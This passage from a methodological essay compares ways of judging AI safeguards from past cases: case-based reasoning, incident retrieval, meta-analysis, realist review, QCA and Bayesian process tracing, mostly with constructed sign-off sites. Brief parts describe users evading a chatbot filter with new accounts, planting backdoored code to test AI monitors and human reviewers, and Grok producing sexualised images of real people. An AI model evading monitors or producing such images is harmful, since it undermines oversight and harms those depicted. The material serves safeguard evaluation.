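Under the original rule, an option that nobody has tried scores zero. With H at 0.9, an untested safeguard would score higher than B, even if it closely resembled a measure that had failed badly. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, consider this default implausible and also count results from similar options. A record of sign-off by one official could then inform a decision about sign-off by two. Gilboa and Schmeidler concede that adding up evidence is not always reasonable, and they don't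 present it as a "canon of rationality".

The theory is mainly an account of how people choose. Pape and Kurtz tested it against experiments in which people learned by trial and error to sort eight objects into two categories. A program that summed over past cases matched the participants' learning better than one that averaged over them. This doesn't show that summing leads to better decisions about safeguards. If managers reason the same way, many loosely relevant success stories may sway them too much.

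### How lawyers argue from cases

Legal reasoning offers a way to compare cases without reducing them to one number. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley, working with Edwina Rissland, built HYPO, a program that constructs arguments about American trade-secret law from a library of 33 cases. It describes each case along 13 legally relevant dimensions, such as how many outsiders the owner had told about the secret. Each dimension favours the owner at one end, and most favour the accused at the other. Later programs simplified the dimensions into factors. Each factor is either present or absent and always favours the same side.

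HYPO counts one precedent as closer to the current case than another only if it shares with that case every relevant dimension the other does, plus at least one more. A precedent that shares three dimensions isn't necessarily closer than one that shares two, because the two may not be among the three. Some precedents therefore can't be ranked against each other, but nobody has to invent weights for the dimensions.

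The program then generates an argument in three steps. One side cites the closest precedent that favors it. The other side distinguishes that precedent by pointing to a relevant difference, and may cite counterexamples. The first side replies by distinguishing the counterexamples or by citing another case to show that it can still win despite the difference.

Arguing about safeguards in this way would require a list of equivalent factors. The evidence on mechanisms suggests some candidates, but few have been tested directly.

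| Safeguard | Factors in its favour | Factors against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off | Reviewers can open the file; they are better at the task than the AI | Reviewers have two minutes per case; managers question every rejection |
| Filter on a chatbot | The same help is hard to find elsewhere | Banned users can open new accounts at no cost; the filter misses the same phrasings as the model's own training |
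| Audit | The findings go to someone who can change the algorithm | No regulator asks what changed afterwards |

In the constructed housing office example, a supporter of sign-off would cite the bank. An opponent could reply that the bank's loan officers learned within months which loans had gone bad, while housing staff rarely find out whether they were right. The opponent could also cite the other housing office as a counterexample. The supporter would answer that this case differs because its staff had two minutes and no access to files, and might then cite an insurer whose reviewers caught errors without any feedback. Both sides would then know to find out whether feedback matters once reviewers have enough time, which they could not have learned from a similarity score of 0.67.

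A legal precedent has force partly because courts are supposed to follow earlier decisions, but a past deployment has no such authority, and its good result may have had nothing to do with the safeguard. Courts have also spent a long time settling which differences between cases count. People who compare safeguards have no agreed list, so they should write down which differences they think count before they look at the results, as they should in meta-regression.

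Thirteen factors that are each present or absent can combine in 8,192 ways, so even a library of several hundred cases would have no exact precedent for most combinations.

### Programs that retrieve AI incidents

Software can now search incident records by meaning as well as by keyword. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Their program converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks incidents by how close their numbers are to those of a new report. It placed the correct incident in the top three for 98.2% of test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search.

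The task was to recognise reports of the same event, which is much easier than finding a useful precedent. Two news stories about a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent will share many details, but a report of a different accident with the same cause, such as a machine that couldn't recognise hazardous goods, might share almost none of them. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that text similarity may miss causal mechanisms that a report doesn't state.

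Other systems retrieve incidents to guide decisions about new products. *RiskRAG* (2025) drafts risk reports from the documentation of similar models and from 649 incidents in the same database. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, offer a more explicit measure of similarity. Their system compares a new product with 2,034 incidents and by default returns the five that score highest on:

score = σ(Σβᵢmᵢ + β_text × text similarity + b)

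Each m records whether the product and the incident match on one of eight features, each β is a learned weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Technology type has the largest weight (1.18), followed by field of application (1.06). The way users interact with the product has the smallest (0.49).

Tang and colleagues compared these recommendations with those of a search based on text alone. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, judged which of two incidents was more relevant to a product without being told which method had picked each one. It chose the feature-based result in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%), and in 128 of 150 (85.3%) for products from the following twenty months. For example, for an email marketing tool, the feature-based method found a case of researchers generating phishing emails with ChatGPT, while the text search returned an incident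 in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

In GPT-4o's judgement, adding the features improved on a plain text search. But GPT-4o also assigned the features and rated the 50,000 product-incident pairs from which the system learned its weights. The system may therefore have learned what GPT-4o rates as relevant, which needn't be what predicts harm. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. That supports using GPT-4o in place of a human reader, but neither set of judgements drew on information about which products later caused harm. A more demanding test would check whether the system had retrieved the right kind of warning for products that later had incidents.

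None of the original eight features describes a safeguard. Tang and colleagues added existing safeguards and 12 other features after a study in which 21 people with AI experience used the system. The expanded version won 91.4% of comparisons against the text search, but the rise from 86.2% is hard to interpret because the criteria for judging relevance had changed too. Participants rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using the system, but the study had no control group, and spending an hour or two thinking about risk without the system might have had the same effect.

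Language models can also reason from the cases they retrieve, with mixed results so far. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) found that models struggled with case-based reasoning unless a formal system of rules did part of the reasoning. When an earlier case was relevant, the models extracted it correctly about 80% of the time. If an argument needs three such cases and the errors are independent, all three will be right only about half the time. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), researchers trained models on example cases to decide which requests to refuse. The models became less harmful and refused fewer harmless requests, perhaps because examples convey context better than a list of rules. Here the cases are part of the safeguard, so the finding doesn't show that past cases can predict how a safeguard will perform elsewhere.

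### What a few cases can support

A single well-documented case can disprove a general claim. If officials at one office had time, files and supportive managers but still approved most of the wrong recommendations, those conditions aren't enough to make sign-off work. One case can also serve as a warning, or supply a design that someone has already tried. Reasoning from one case is attractive for new safeguards and for harms too rare to study statistically, because it doesn't require a large sample.

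The most similar past case gives much weaker grounds for a forecast. Its outcome may have been due to chance, and a search that always returns five incidents will do so even when nothing in the library is comparable. Aamodt and Plaza describe matching with a minimum level of similarity, and a search tool for safeguards should be able to report that no case meets that minimum. An empty result wouldn't mean that the new deployment is safe, because similar failures may have gone unreported.

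A library of failures also lacks a base rate, which is how common a feature or an outcome is among all deployments. Suppose a library contains 40 failures of sign-off, and reviewers had less than three minutes per case in 30 of them. If three-quarters of all offices with sign-off allow so little time, hurried offices fail no more often than others. If only a quarter do, hurried offices fail nine times as often. The library would look the same in both situations. Both calculations also assume that all failures are equally likely to become public.

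Kumar and colleagues recommend using their registry of agent incidents to retrieve cases, not to estimate how well controls work. Even retrieval will be patchy, though, because the registry's information on safeguards has gaps.

Records of near misses would help fill the gap, because they show safeguards working, as when an official catches a dangerous error at the last moment. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has occurred. They also found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, although established high-risk industries collect them routinely. Near misses would still leave out the deployments where nothing notable happened. A random sample of those deployments, described with the same features as the failures, would let a reader check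 whether hurried reviewers are more common where sign-off fails.

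## Do the three methods reach the same answer from the same reports?

Reviewers have applied two of the three methods, meta-analysis and realist synthesis, to the same 18 studies of school meals. The studies tested whether feeding disadvantaged children at school improves their growth, attendance and learning. They span five continents and eight decades, and the programmes differed in food, staff and setting.

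### Two reviews of the same school meals

The Cochrane review *School feeding for improving the physical and psychosocial health of disadvantaged students* (Kristjansson, Petticrew and colleagues, 2007) pooled results where possible. In three randomised trials in poorer countries, children who got school meals gained 0.39 kg more than other children over an average of 19 months (95% interval 0.11 to 0.67). In three non-randomised studies, the extra gain was 0.71 kg in about 11 months. For height, the randomised trials showed no clear benefit, while the non-randomised studies showed an extra 1.4 cm, with an I² of 96%. The review concluded that school meals may have some small benefits.

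Eight of the 18 studies could not be used in any of these calculations, mostly because they lacked standard deviations. There was also too little data for a meta-regression on how schools had run their programmes. The pooled figures were therefore of little use to a government choosing what to serve or to whom.

Greenhalgh, Kristjansson and Robinson (2007), in *Realist review to understand the efficacy of school feeding programmes*, went back to the same 18 studies to answer that question. They recorded each study's results and setting, what staff actually did, and why the researchers had expected meals to help. Some trials aimed to correct a long-term lack of nutrients, and others to relieve hunger before lessons. Meals might also attract children to school or make them feel looked after.

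Greenhalgh and colleagues found that the most common reason for failure was a mistaken theory, such as trying to correct a deficiency that the children didn't have. They advised governments to concentrate on pupils with documented deficiencies and to test the food with local people first. In one pilot, a quarter of the children rejected a milk supplement even when it was chocolate-flavoured, so the researchers switched to a low-lactose version, which had a significant effect on growth. An average weight gain can't show why such a change was needed.

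The realist review also graded its explanations. It found strong evidence, across many trials, for targeting real deficiencies and making sure that children eat the food. It found only limited evidence that school meals improve what families eat at home, because one Canadian study found an improvement and two studies in poorer countries did not. It conjectured that better nutrition and health literacy would break the cycle of poverty between generations, and left this for future studies to test.

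### How well the realist explanation holds up

The claim about deficiencies rests partly on British trials of school milk. Two trials in the 1920s, when many families were short of food, found that milk improved growth, but a trial in the 1970s found no significant benefit. Greenhalgh and colleagues attribute the difference to how well nourished the children were. However, only the 1970s trial assigned children at random. Kristjansson and colleagues found that non-randomised studies tended to show larger gains. They also caution that the milk in the 1970s trial supplied only about 5% of the recommended daily energy.

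Comparing trials in this way gives weaker evidence than comparing children within one trial. *Subgroup comparisons within and across studies in meta-analysis* (2025) calls the first kind of evidence "synthesis-generated" and the second "study-generated", and warns that mixing them can bias estimates of who benefits. In the school-meals review, the within-trial evidence on growth came mainly from Jamaica. Undernourished children there grew an extra 0.30 cm with school breakfasts and well-nourished children an extra 0.17 cm, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.40). There was no sign of a difference for weight (p = 0.97).

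The evidence on mental performance is more favourable but harder to interpret. In another Jamaican trial, breakfast improved verbal fluency only in underweight children. In a Peruvian trial, vocabulary improved most in the heavier children. The researchers argued that poor children there are often short but of normal weight for their height, so the heavier ones were probably less well nourished. They may be right, but if both low and high weight can indicate poor nourishment, almost any result will fit the theory.

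The two reviews also aren't independent. Greenhalgh and Kristjansson worked on both, and Greenhalgh had already extracted information about how the programmes worked for the Cochrane review. Their agreement that school meals can help should therefore count as a single reading of 18 studies. Greenhalgh and colleagues add that they couldn't tell whether a programme had left something out or had just not reported it, because medical journals impose strict word limits. Most records of AI incidents have the same gap, because they don't include what happened to any safeguard.

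Later evidence weakened one finding that both reviews had accepted. In 2007, Kristjansson and colleagues estimated that school meals in poorer countries added four to six days of attendance a year, and the realist review listed better attendance among the ways meals might work. Cochrane's *Can school meal programs improve health and educational goals in children*, which summarises a December 2025 update covering 40 studies, reports small gains in mathematics and enrolment but little or no effect on attendance. Cochrane has little confidence in the attendance result, partly because the trials differ so much. Using a second method gave no protection here because the realist review drew on the same trials as the 2007 review.

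The update also tried to find out whether the most disadvantaged children benefit most. According to Cochrane's *School feeding programs lead to modest but meaningful results*, too few studies reported the data needed for firm conclusions. Eighteen years after the realist review, its main advice remained plausible but poorly tested.

### Three explanations for the six constructed sites

The six hypothetical sites with human sign-off raise the same difficulty in a simpler form. Suppose their risk ratios stay the same, but the reports describe three insurers and three benefit agencies instead of the working conditions used earlier to illustrate a realist review.

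| Constructed site | Risk ratio | Sector | Files per reviewer per day | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | Insurer | 16 | Recommendation and source documents |
| B | 0.30 | Insurer | 20 | Recommendation and source documents |
| C | 0.35 | Insurer | 12 | Recommendation and source documents |
| D | 0.90 | Benefit agency | 240 | Recommendation only |
| E | 1.00 | Benefit agency | 180 | Recommendation only |
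| F | 1.10 | Benefit agency | 300 | Recommendation only |

In an eight-hour day, the insurers' reviewers have 24 to 40 minutes per file and the agencies' reviewers have about two minutes. Sign-off greatly reduced wrongful decisions at the insurers but made no clear difference at the agencies.

A meta-analyst who splits the constructed sites into these two groups gets a pooled risk ratio of 0.30 for the insurers (95% interval 0.24 to 0.37) and 1.00 for the agencies (0.79 to 1.25). The difference between the groups accounts for 54.9 of the total Q of 56.8, and the remaining 1.9 is less than chance alone would usually produce. The split therefore explains essentially all the heterogeneity and describes the sites far better than the overall average of 0.54.

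But the analyst could label the groups "insurers and agencies", "light and heavy workloads" or "with and without documents", and every number would be the same. Meta-regression doesn't help either. Suppose the model gives each site a 1 for a light workload, for document access and for being an insurer, and a 0 otherwise:

y = b₀ + b₁(light workload) + b₂(documents) + b₃(insurer)

Sites A to C score 1 on all three characteristics and sites D to F score 0 on all three, so the results determine only the sum b₁ + b₂ + b₃, which is −1.21 on the log scale. Workload could account for all of that sum or none of it. Most statistical software would drop two of the three characteristics or report an error. An analyst who had recorded only the sector would get no such warning, and might report with great confidence that sign-off works for insurers.

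A realist reviewer would state the three explanations as rival theories, each with its own mechanism:

- Reviewers with few files have time to check each recommendation, so they catch errors.
- Reviewers with the source documents can see when a recommendation contradicts them. Without the documents, extra time is of little use.
- Insurers lose money or customers through wrongful decisions, so their managers support reviewers who overrule the software. Claimants can't take their benefits to another agency, so its managers have less reason to care.

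Which theory is right matters because they imply very different spending. If workload is the cause, constructed site D would need 15 times as many reviewers to match site A. If documents are the cause, site D might only need to add a link to the approval screen. If the cause is how insurers treat errors, neither change would help much until managers had a reason to want errors found.

The reviewer might reasonably suspect that time and documents are both necessary, since someone with only the recommendation has nothing to compare it with. That suspicion comes from general knowledge of how people check things, not from the six constructed results, which would be the same if it were wrong.

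Suppose a seventh constructed site, an insurer whose reviewers would handle 250 files a day, searches the six cases for a precedent. If it matches on sector, it retrieves sites A to C and expects a risk ratio of 0.30. If it matches on workload, it retrieves sites D to F and expects a risk ratio of 1.00. An insurer that now makes 1,000 wrongful decisions a year would therefore expect to prevent 700 of them if it matched on sector and none if it matched on workload.

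Giving both features equal weight doesn't resolve this, because all six past cases then have the same similarity score and averaging them on the log scale gives 0.54 again. Adding document access as a third feature would break the tie, but only because the new insurer would then match one group on two of the three features. That group would be the other insurers if the new insurer's reviewers could see the documents, and the agencies if they couldn't.

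### Showing which combinations are missing

*Qualitative comparative analysis* (QCA) shows this gap in the evidence. The sociologist Charles Ragin began developing it in the late 1980s to compare countries, where researchers usually have few cases and many possible causes. QCA treats each case as a combination of conditions and lists every possible combination in a truth table, with the outcome of the cases that have it. With k yes-or-no conditions, the table has 2ᵏ rows. Rows with no cases, or too few to judge, are called logical remainders.

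Ragin and Sonnett (2004), in *Between Complexity and Parsimony*, illustrate the problem with invented data on 19 countries. Six have strong unions, strong left-wing parties and generous welfare states. Eight have strong unions but weak left-wing parties, five have neither, and none of these 13 has a generous welfare state. Strong left-wing parties therefore predict generous welfare perfectly, and a researcher using a standard statistical analysis would identify them as the cause. But every generous country also has strong unions, so the cause could be the combination of the two. The data include no country with strong left-wing parties and weak unions, which a researcher would need to decide between these explanations.

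In that example one row out of four is empty. For the constructed sign-off sites, it is six out of eight.

| Light workload | Documents | Insurer | Constructed sites | Did sign-off help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A, B, C | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Unknown |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | Unknown |
| Yes | No | No | None | Unknown |
| No | Yes | Yes | None | Unknown |
| No | Yes | No | None | Unknown |
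| No | No | Yes | None | Unknown |
| No | No | No | D, E, F | No |

Each empty row could have either outcome, so 2⁶ = 64 completed tables fit the six reports. The seventh constructed site also falls in an empty row, whether or not its reviewers see the documents. Six hundred more sites like the first six would make the two known rows more certain but leave the other six rows empty.

QCA offers two main ways to deal with empty rows. The cautious one is to assume nothing about them. With L for a light workload, D for documents, I for an insurer and H for a site where sign-off helps, the result is:

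L · D · I → H

This means the three conditions together are sufficient for sign-off to help. This conclusion is safe, but a benefit agency can't use it because it covers only insurers that have documents and a light workload.

The other way is to assign each empty row whichever outcome makes the answer simplest. Here this gives three equally short answers: L → H, D → H and I → H. Ragin and Sonnett insist that researchers who do this examine their assumptions. I → H, for example, assumes that sign-off would help at an insurer whose reviewers had 300 files a day and no documents. Few people who have done such work would believe that. L → H assumes that agency reviewers with plenty of time but no documents would also catch errors, which is only slightly easier to accept.

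The combination L · D → H requires only one assumption, that sign-off would also help at an agency with light workloads and documents. This seems the most plausible of these answers, but it is still a judgement about sites that nobody has observed, and another analyst could defend a different one. QCA's advantage over a regression on a single characteristic is that it makes the assumption explicit, so people who know the work can dispute it.

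QCA has drawbacks too. It is simplest when every condition is a yes or a no, so someone has to choose where to draw the line. In the constructed example, any cut-off between 20 and 180 files a day produces the same table, so the sites give no basis for classifying an office with 100. A risk ratio of 0.70 would also be hard to classify as help or no help. Some versions of QCA allow partial membership, so a site can be mostly but not fully in the "light workload" group, but researchers still have to justify the scale.

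Thomas, O'Mara-Eves and Brunton (2014), in *Using qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in systematic reviews of complex interventions*, applied QCA to 12 trials of community programmes that encouraged breastfeeding. Their first theories, which failed, were based on three conditions: whether local people defined the health need, whether they helped to design the programme, and whether lay people led its delivery. The trials covered six of the eight possible combinations of these conditions, a far better spread than in the constructed example.

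Even so, these conditions didn't explain why some programmes worked much better than others. Five programmes were led by lay people and had neither of the other features, yet their odds ratios (the odds of breastfeeding with the programme divided by the odds without it) ranged from 1.7 to 8.5. The team therefore looked for other differences and added two conditions they called quality and intensity. In their data, all five intensive programmes had odds ratios above 2.7, but only one of the other seven did.

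Intensity is a believable explanation, but the researchers found it after they had seen the results. Five conditions also give 32 possible combinations, and the 12 trials cover just nine of them. Every condition a reviewer adds to explain an exception doubles the number of possible combinations, leaving fewer trials, on average, for each one.

### What each method contributes, and in what order

The three methods agree that sign-off helped at constructed sites A, B and C but not at D, E and F, and none can show why. They address different questions, and each is most prone to a different error.

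| Method | Question it answers | Minimum data | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | How large is the effect on average, and how much does it vary? | Counts of harm and denominators, with and without the safeguard, from at least two comparable deployments; about five for a prediction interval | A pooled risk ratio, a measure of heterogeneity and a prediction interval | Applying the average to a deployment it doesn't describe, or crediting one of several characteristics that occur together |
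| Realist synthesis | How does the safeguard work, and under what conditions? | Accounts of what people did and in what setting, from deployments with different outcomes | Theories that link context, mechanism and outcome | Fitting an explanation to results that are already known |
| Case-based reasoning | What happened in the deployments most like this one? | One well-described case with a known outcome, and a view on which features matter | A precedent, a warning or a provisional forecast | Matching on a feature that has no influence on the outcome |

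When time allows, it makes sense to start with the realist question. Before extracting results, reviewers can write down how the safeguard might work and which conditions each theory depends on. That list determines what to record about every deployment. If nobody had thought of document access, the reports from the constructed sites might never have mentioned it, and the analyst would not have known of any explanation other than workload.

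Meta-analysis can come next if the reports contain denominators and comparable outcomes. It shows whether the results vary by more than chance, and so whether there is any variation for the theories to explain. A truth table then shows which theories could be told apart using the available sites. Case-based reasoning comes last because its similarity score needs weights, which come from the theories that have not been ruled out.

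The school-meals researchers started with the pooled results and then turned to theories. Some of them later ran the two kinds of review side by side, with shared objectives, on programmes for younger children. *Supplementary feeding for improving the health of disadvantaged infants and children* (Kristjansson, Francis and colleagues, 2016) included 34 studies in its systematic review, 26 of them with data suitable for meta-analysis, and 61 in its realist review. In the randomised trials, children who received extra food gained 0.12 kg more over six months than those who didn't.

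Like the school-meals review, the realist part of that review found that success depends on someone making sure the child eats the food. Its data also showed that children took in 36% of the supplement's energy when families received it at home, and 85% when they ate it at a preschool or day-care centre. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the figures don't prove that supervision causes better growth. They do show a large loss at the point where the theory predicts one, which neither a pooled weight gain nor a list of theories would have shown alone.

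This order isn't always possible. If reports lack denominators, as most public records of AI safeguards do, reviewers can still develop theories and compare cases, but they can't estimate the size of an effect. A manager who has to decide within days may have to start with the most similar cases. Retrieving the best match under each theory is then safer than retrieving a single best match overall. The insurer in the constructed example, with 250 files a day, would see both 0.30 and 1.00 before deciding, and would know that its choice depended on whether workload matters.

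## How can a claimed mechanism be tested?

At the six constructed sites, light workloads and access to the source documents always occur together, so comparing the sites cannot show which of the two conditions makes sign-off work. An analyst needs evidence from within one site, or needs to change one condition without changing the other.

Research on human oversight supports taking both explanations seriously. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that oversight capacity depends on reviewers' workload and the evidence they have. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether overseers have the right information, whether they can detect the relevant cues, and whether they interpret those cues correctly. Reviewers without the documents lack the information, while those with 240 files a day might have it but still overlook the cue.

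### Clues from inside one site

*Process tracing* means searching within a single case for evidence that would exist if one explanation were true but probably wouldn't if its rivals were. Tilley did something similar when he checked what time of day thefts happened in Wolverhampton.

Suppose that the number of files at constructed site A varies from day to day, and that reviewers catch a larger share of errors on days with fewer files. An analyst thinks this finding has a probability of 0.8 if the workload theory (W) is right. If the documents theory (D) is right, the probability is only 0.2, because reviewers can open the documents on every day. Before looking, the analyst gave each theory a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of W after the finding, E:

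P(W | E) = P(E | W)P(W) / [P(E | W)P(W) + P(E | D)P(D)]

= (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The result could have counted against the workload theory, because the theory's probability would have fallen to 0.2 if reviewers had caught no more errors on quiet days than on busy days.

The figure of 0.8 depends on the assumption that one of the two theories is right. But reviewers may need both time and documents. At constructed site A, where the documents are always available, this combined theory also predicts better results on quiet days. If the analyst starts with a probability of one third for each theory and gives the combined theory a likelihood of 0.8, the same as for workload alone, those two theories both end at 0.44 and documents alone ends at 0.11. Constructed site D would provide a better test because its reviewers never see the documents, so the combined theory predicts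 no improvement on quiet days. Finding better results on quiet days there would raise workload alone to 0.67.

An analyst can also easily count the same clue many times. If quiet days also bring simpler files, ten quiet days all share that flaw as evidence for workload, so they are not ten independent clues. An analyst who treated them as independent, each favouring workload by 4 to 1, would get odds of more than a million to one.

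### Four kinds of test

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified clues by two properties: how certain they are to appear if a theory is right, and how unlikely they are to appear if it is wrong. A *hoop test* looks for a clue that should appear if the theory is right, such as proof that a murder suspect was in town that day. A *smoking-gun test* looks for a clue that would be hard to explain if the theory were wrong. A *doubly decisive* test has both properties, and a *straw in the wind* has little of either.

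The table applies these tests to the workload theory at the constructed sites, with documents as the only rival explanation. All the probabilities are invented, including the starting probability of 0.5 for the workload theory.

| Test | Constructed clue | Probability if workload is right | Probability if documents are right | Belief in workload if the clue appears | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
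| Straw in the wind | Reviewers say in a survey that they feel rushed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | Logs show less time per file on busy days | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | A reviewer tells a colleague that the queue is too long to check anything | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Doubly decisive | Site D cuts its workload without adding documents, and reviewers then catch most errors | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

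The guide BetterEvaluation warns that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available in evaluations. In the table, getting it requires an experiment.

Early accounts treated some of these tests as all or nothing, so a theory that failed a hoop test was considered wrong. Beach and Pedersen treated certainty and uniqueness as matters of degree in their 2013 book on process tracing. Humphreys and Jacobs built a full statistical method on that idea in *Mixing Methods* (2015).

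In a probabilistic test, the conclusion depends on both the starting belief and the clue. In the *Supplementary Materials* to that paper, Humphreys and Jacobs point out that even a failed hoop test should barely affect someone who had very good reason to believe the theory. With the constructed numbers, an analyst who first gave the theory a probability of 0.99 would still give it 0.93 after the hoop test failed, and one who started at 0.01 would reach only 0.13 after finding the smoking gun. A supplier that is sure of its product and a sceptical regulator could therefore read the same logs and disagree. Publishing the two likelihoods as well as the final figure would let both see how much the evidence contributed.

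These likelihoods are usually judgements. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* describes them as rational degrees of belief, given limited information. An analyst who chooses them after seeing the clue can reach almost any answer, so it makes sense to write them down first. Humphreys and Jacobs found surprisingly few process-tracing studies with explicit reasoning about such probabilities.

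### Combining clues with comparisons between cases

*Mixing Methods* combines evidence from within individual cases with data across cases. Applied to sign-off, its method would divide claims into four types: those that sign-off corrects, those it makes wrong, those that are right with or without it, and those that are wrong with or without it. The average effect of sign-off is the share of claims it corrects minus the share it makes wrong.

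When an official signs off on a claim and the decision is right, the sign-off may have corrected an error, or the decision may have been right anyway. We can't tell which from the outcome alone. A log entry showing that the official opened the file and changed the recommendation is a clue that the sign-off corrected it.

Humphreys and Jacobs illustrate the cross-case part with economic crises and the collapse of authoritarian regimes. In their example, crises occur in half of all regimes at random, and two hypotheses are equally likely at the start: either every regime collapses if and only if it has a crisis, or crises make no difference and half of all regimes collapse anyway. A researcher draws two regimes at random and finds that one had a crisis and collapsed, while the other had no crisis and survived. The chance of this draw is 1/2 if crises always matter and 1/8 if they never do,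 so the probability that they matter rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Suppose the researcher then studies the collapsed regime and finds a clue that is four times as likely if the crisis caused the collapse as if it did not. The odds that the crisis was the cause rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94.

For the six constructed sites, the cross-case data don't help choose between the workload and documents theories, because the results are equally likely under both. Only the clue about quiet days helps distinguish them, so the answer stays at 0.8.

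The method also allows for uncertainty about how often a clue appears. Suppose an analyst knows that a clue appears in 10% of claims that would have been right without sign-off, but doesn't know how often it appears in claims that sign-off corrected. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, finding the clue raises the probability that sign-off corrected the claim from 0.5 to 0.83.

Results can depend heavily on the assumptions, though. Another example in the supplement has three possible states of the world, and observing a single case doubles the expected average effect from 0.2 to 0.4. A researcher who had started from a different set of states would have got a different number. With only a few deployment reports, the final probability is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

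### Planting errors to test reviewers

A site can also insert wrong recommendations on purpose and count how many its reviewers reject. It knows how many it inserted, so it can calculate the share rejected, which ordinary records don't allow because they lack the total number of errors.

Constructed site D could use planted errors to separate the theories by assigning reviewers at random to four working conditions.

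| Condition at constructed site D | Workload theory | Documents theory | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 files a day, recommendation only | Catch few | Catch few | Catch few |
| 240 files a day, with documents | Catch few | Catch most | Catch few |
| 16 files a day, recommendation only | Catch most | Catch few | Catch few |
| 16 files a day, with documents | Catch most | Catch most | Catch most |

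The two middle rows distinguish all three theories, and none of the six constructed reports covers the combination in either row. The test can also be small. With the conventional settings used earlier for the filter trial, the site would need about 40 planted errors in each condition to detect a difference between catching 30% and 60% of errors. It would need more if only a few reviewers handled them all.

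Researchers have already used planted errors to measure how often experts miss an AI's mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings planted among correct ones. They caught 29% of errors two points off and 55% of those four points off, so a site that plants only large errors can overestimate how well its reviewers catch mistakes.

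The experts also disputed 10% of the correct ratings. False alarms like these matter most when errors are rare. If 2% of an office's recommendations were wrong, reviewers who caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as these experts would flag about 107 in every 1,000 recommendations, and only 9 of those would be real errors.

Some mistakes are also much harder to notice than others. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may have the same difficulty with a claim that leaves out a relevant illness. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and says that nobody knows how well the planted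 errors match those in real papers.

A planted-error test assumes that the errors resemble real ones, that reviewers can't recognise them, and that reviewers work as they normally would. The last assumption is doubtful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planted faults partly to keep reviewers alert. If that works, the test is itself a safeguard, and the catch rate will be higher than at offices without such tests. The site also has to withdraw every planted error before it affects a claimant.

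Catching an error does no good if the reviewer's objection doesn't change the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

AI companies could run these tests on their own staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and publishing the share that neither AI monitors nor human staff notice. It adds that nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

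### Changing a safeguard and comparing outcomes

Planting errors measures what reviewers catch, while changing the safeguard can show what happens to real claims. The table shows how four designs could test the documents theory at the constructed sites.

| Design | Use at the constructed sites | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | D, E and F add a link to the documents in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison | Waiting sites don't change in anticipation or copy the others |
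| Temporary withdrawal | A hides the documents on randomly chosen days | Reviewers behave as if the change were permanent, and nothing carries over from one day to the next |
| Interrupted time series | D adds the link on one date and compares later errors with the earlier trend | The trend would have continued, and nothing else changed at that time |
| Unaffected outcome | D also counts errors in payments that bypass sign-off | Other changes would affect both kinds of error equally, and the link affects only one |

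A staged rollout at three sites gives weak evidence. Three sites can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect match between the rollout and the improvements would occur by chance one time in six. Temporary withdrawal gives many more comparisons but exposes claimants to more errors. Site A could reduce that risk by having a second person check each decision made on withdrawal days before it takes effect.

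The usual model for an interrupted time series is:

yₜ = b₀ + b₁t + b₂Aₜ + b₃(t − T)Aₜ + eₜ

Here y is the error rate in week t, and A is 0 before the change at time T and 1 afterwards. b₁ is the original trend, b₂ is the immediate jump, and b₃ is the change in slope. To estimate these, the analyst needs many weeks of data from before the change and has to account for how neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other.

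An outcome that the link can't affect can reveal another cause of an improvement. If wrongful stops at constructed site D fell from 100 a month to 50 after it added the link, the risk ratio would be 0.5. But if errors in payments that bypass sign-off also fell from 100 to 60 over the same period, something else, such as a better model, would probably explain much of the improvement. Dividing 0.5 by 0.6, the ratio for the payment errors, leaves about 0.83 for the link itself.

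### The restrictions on Grok's image editing

In January 2026 outsiders measured harm before and after a change to a widely used AI product. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owns the social network X. People on X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photo that someone else had posted, and many asked it to undress women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

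X responded around 8 January by limiting image generation on the network to paying users. On 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

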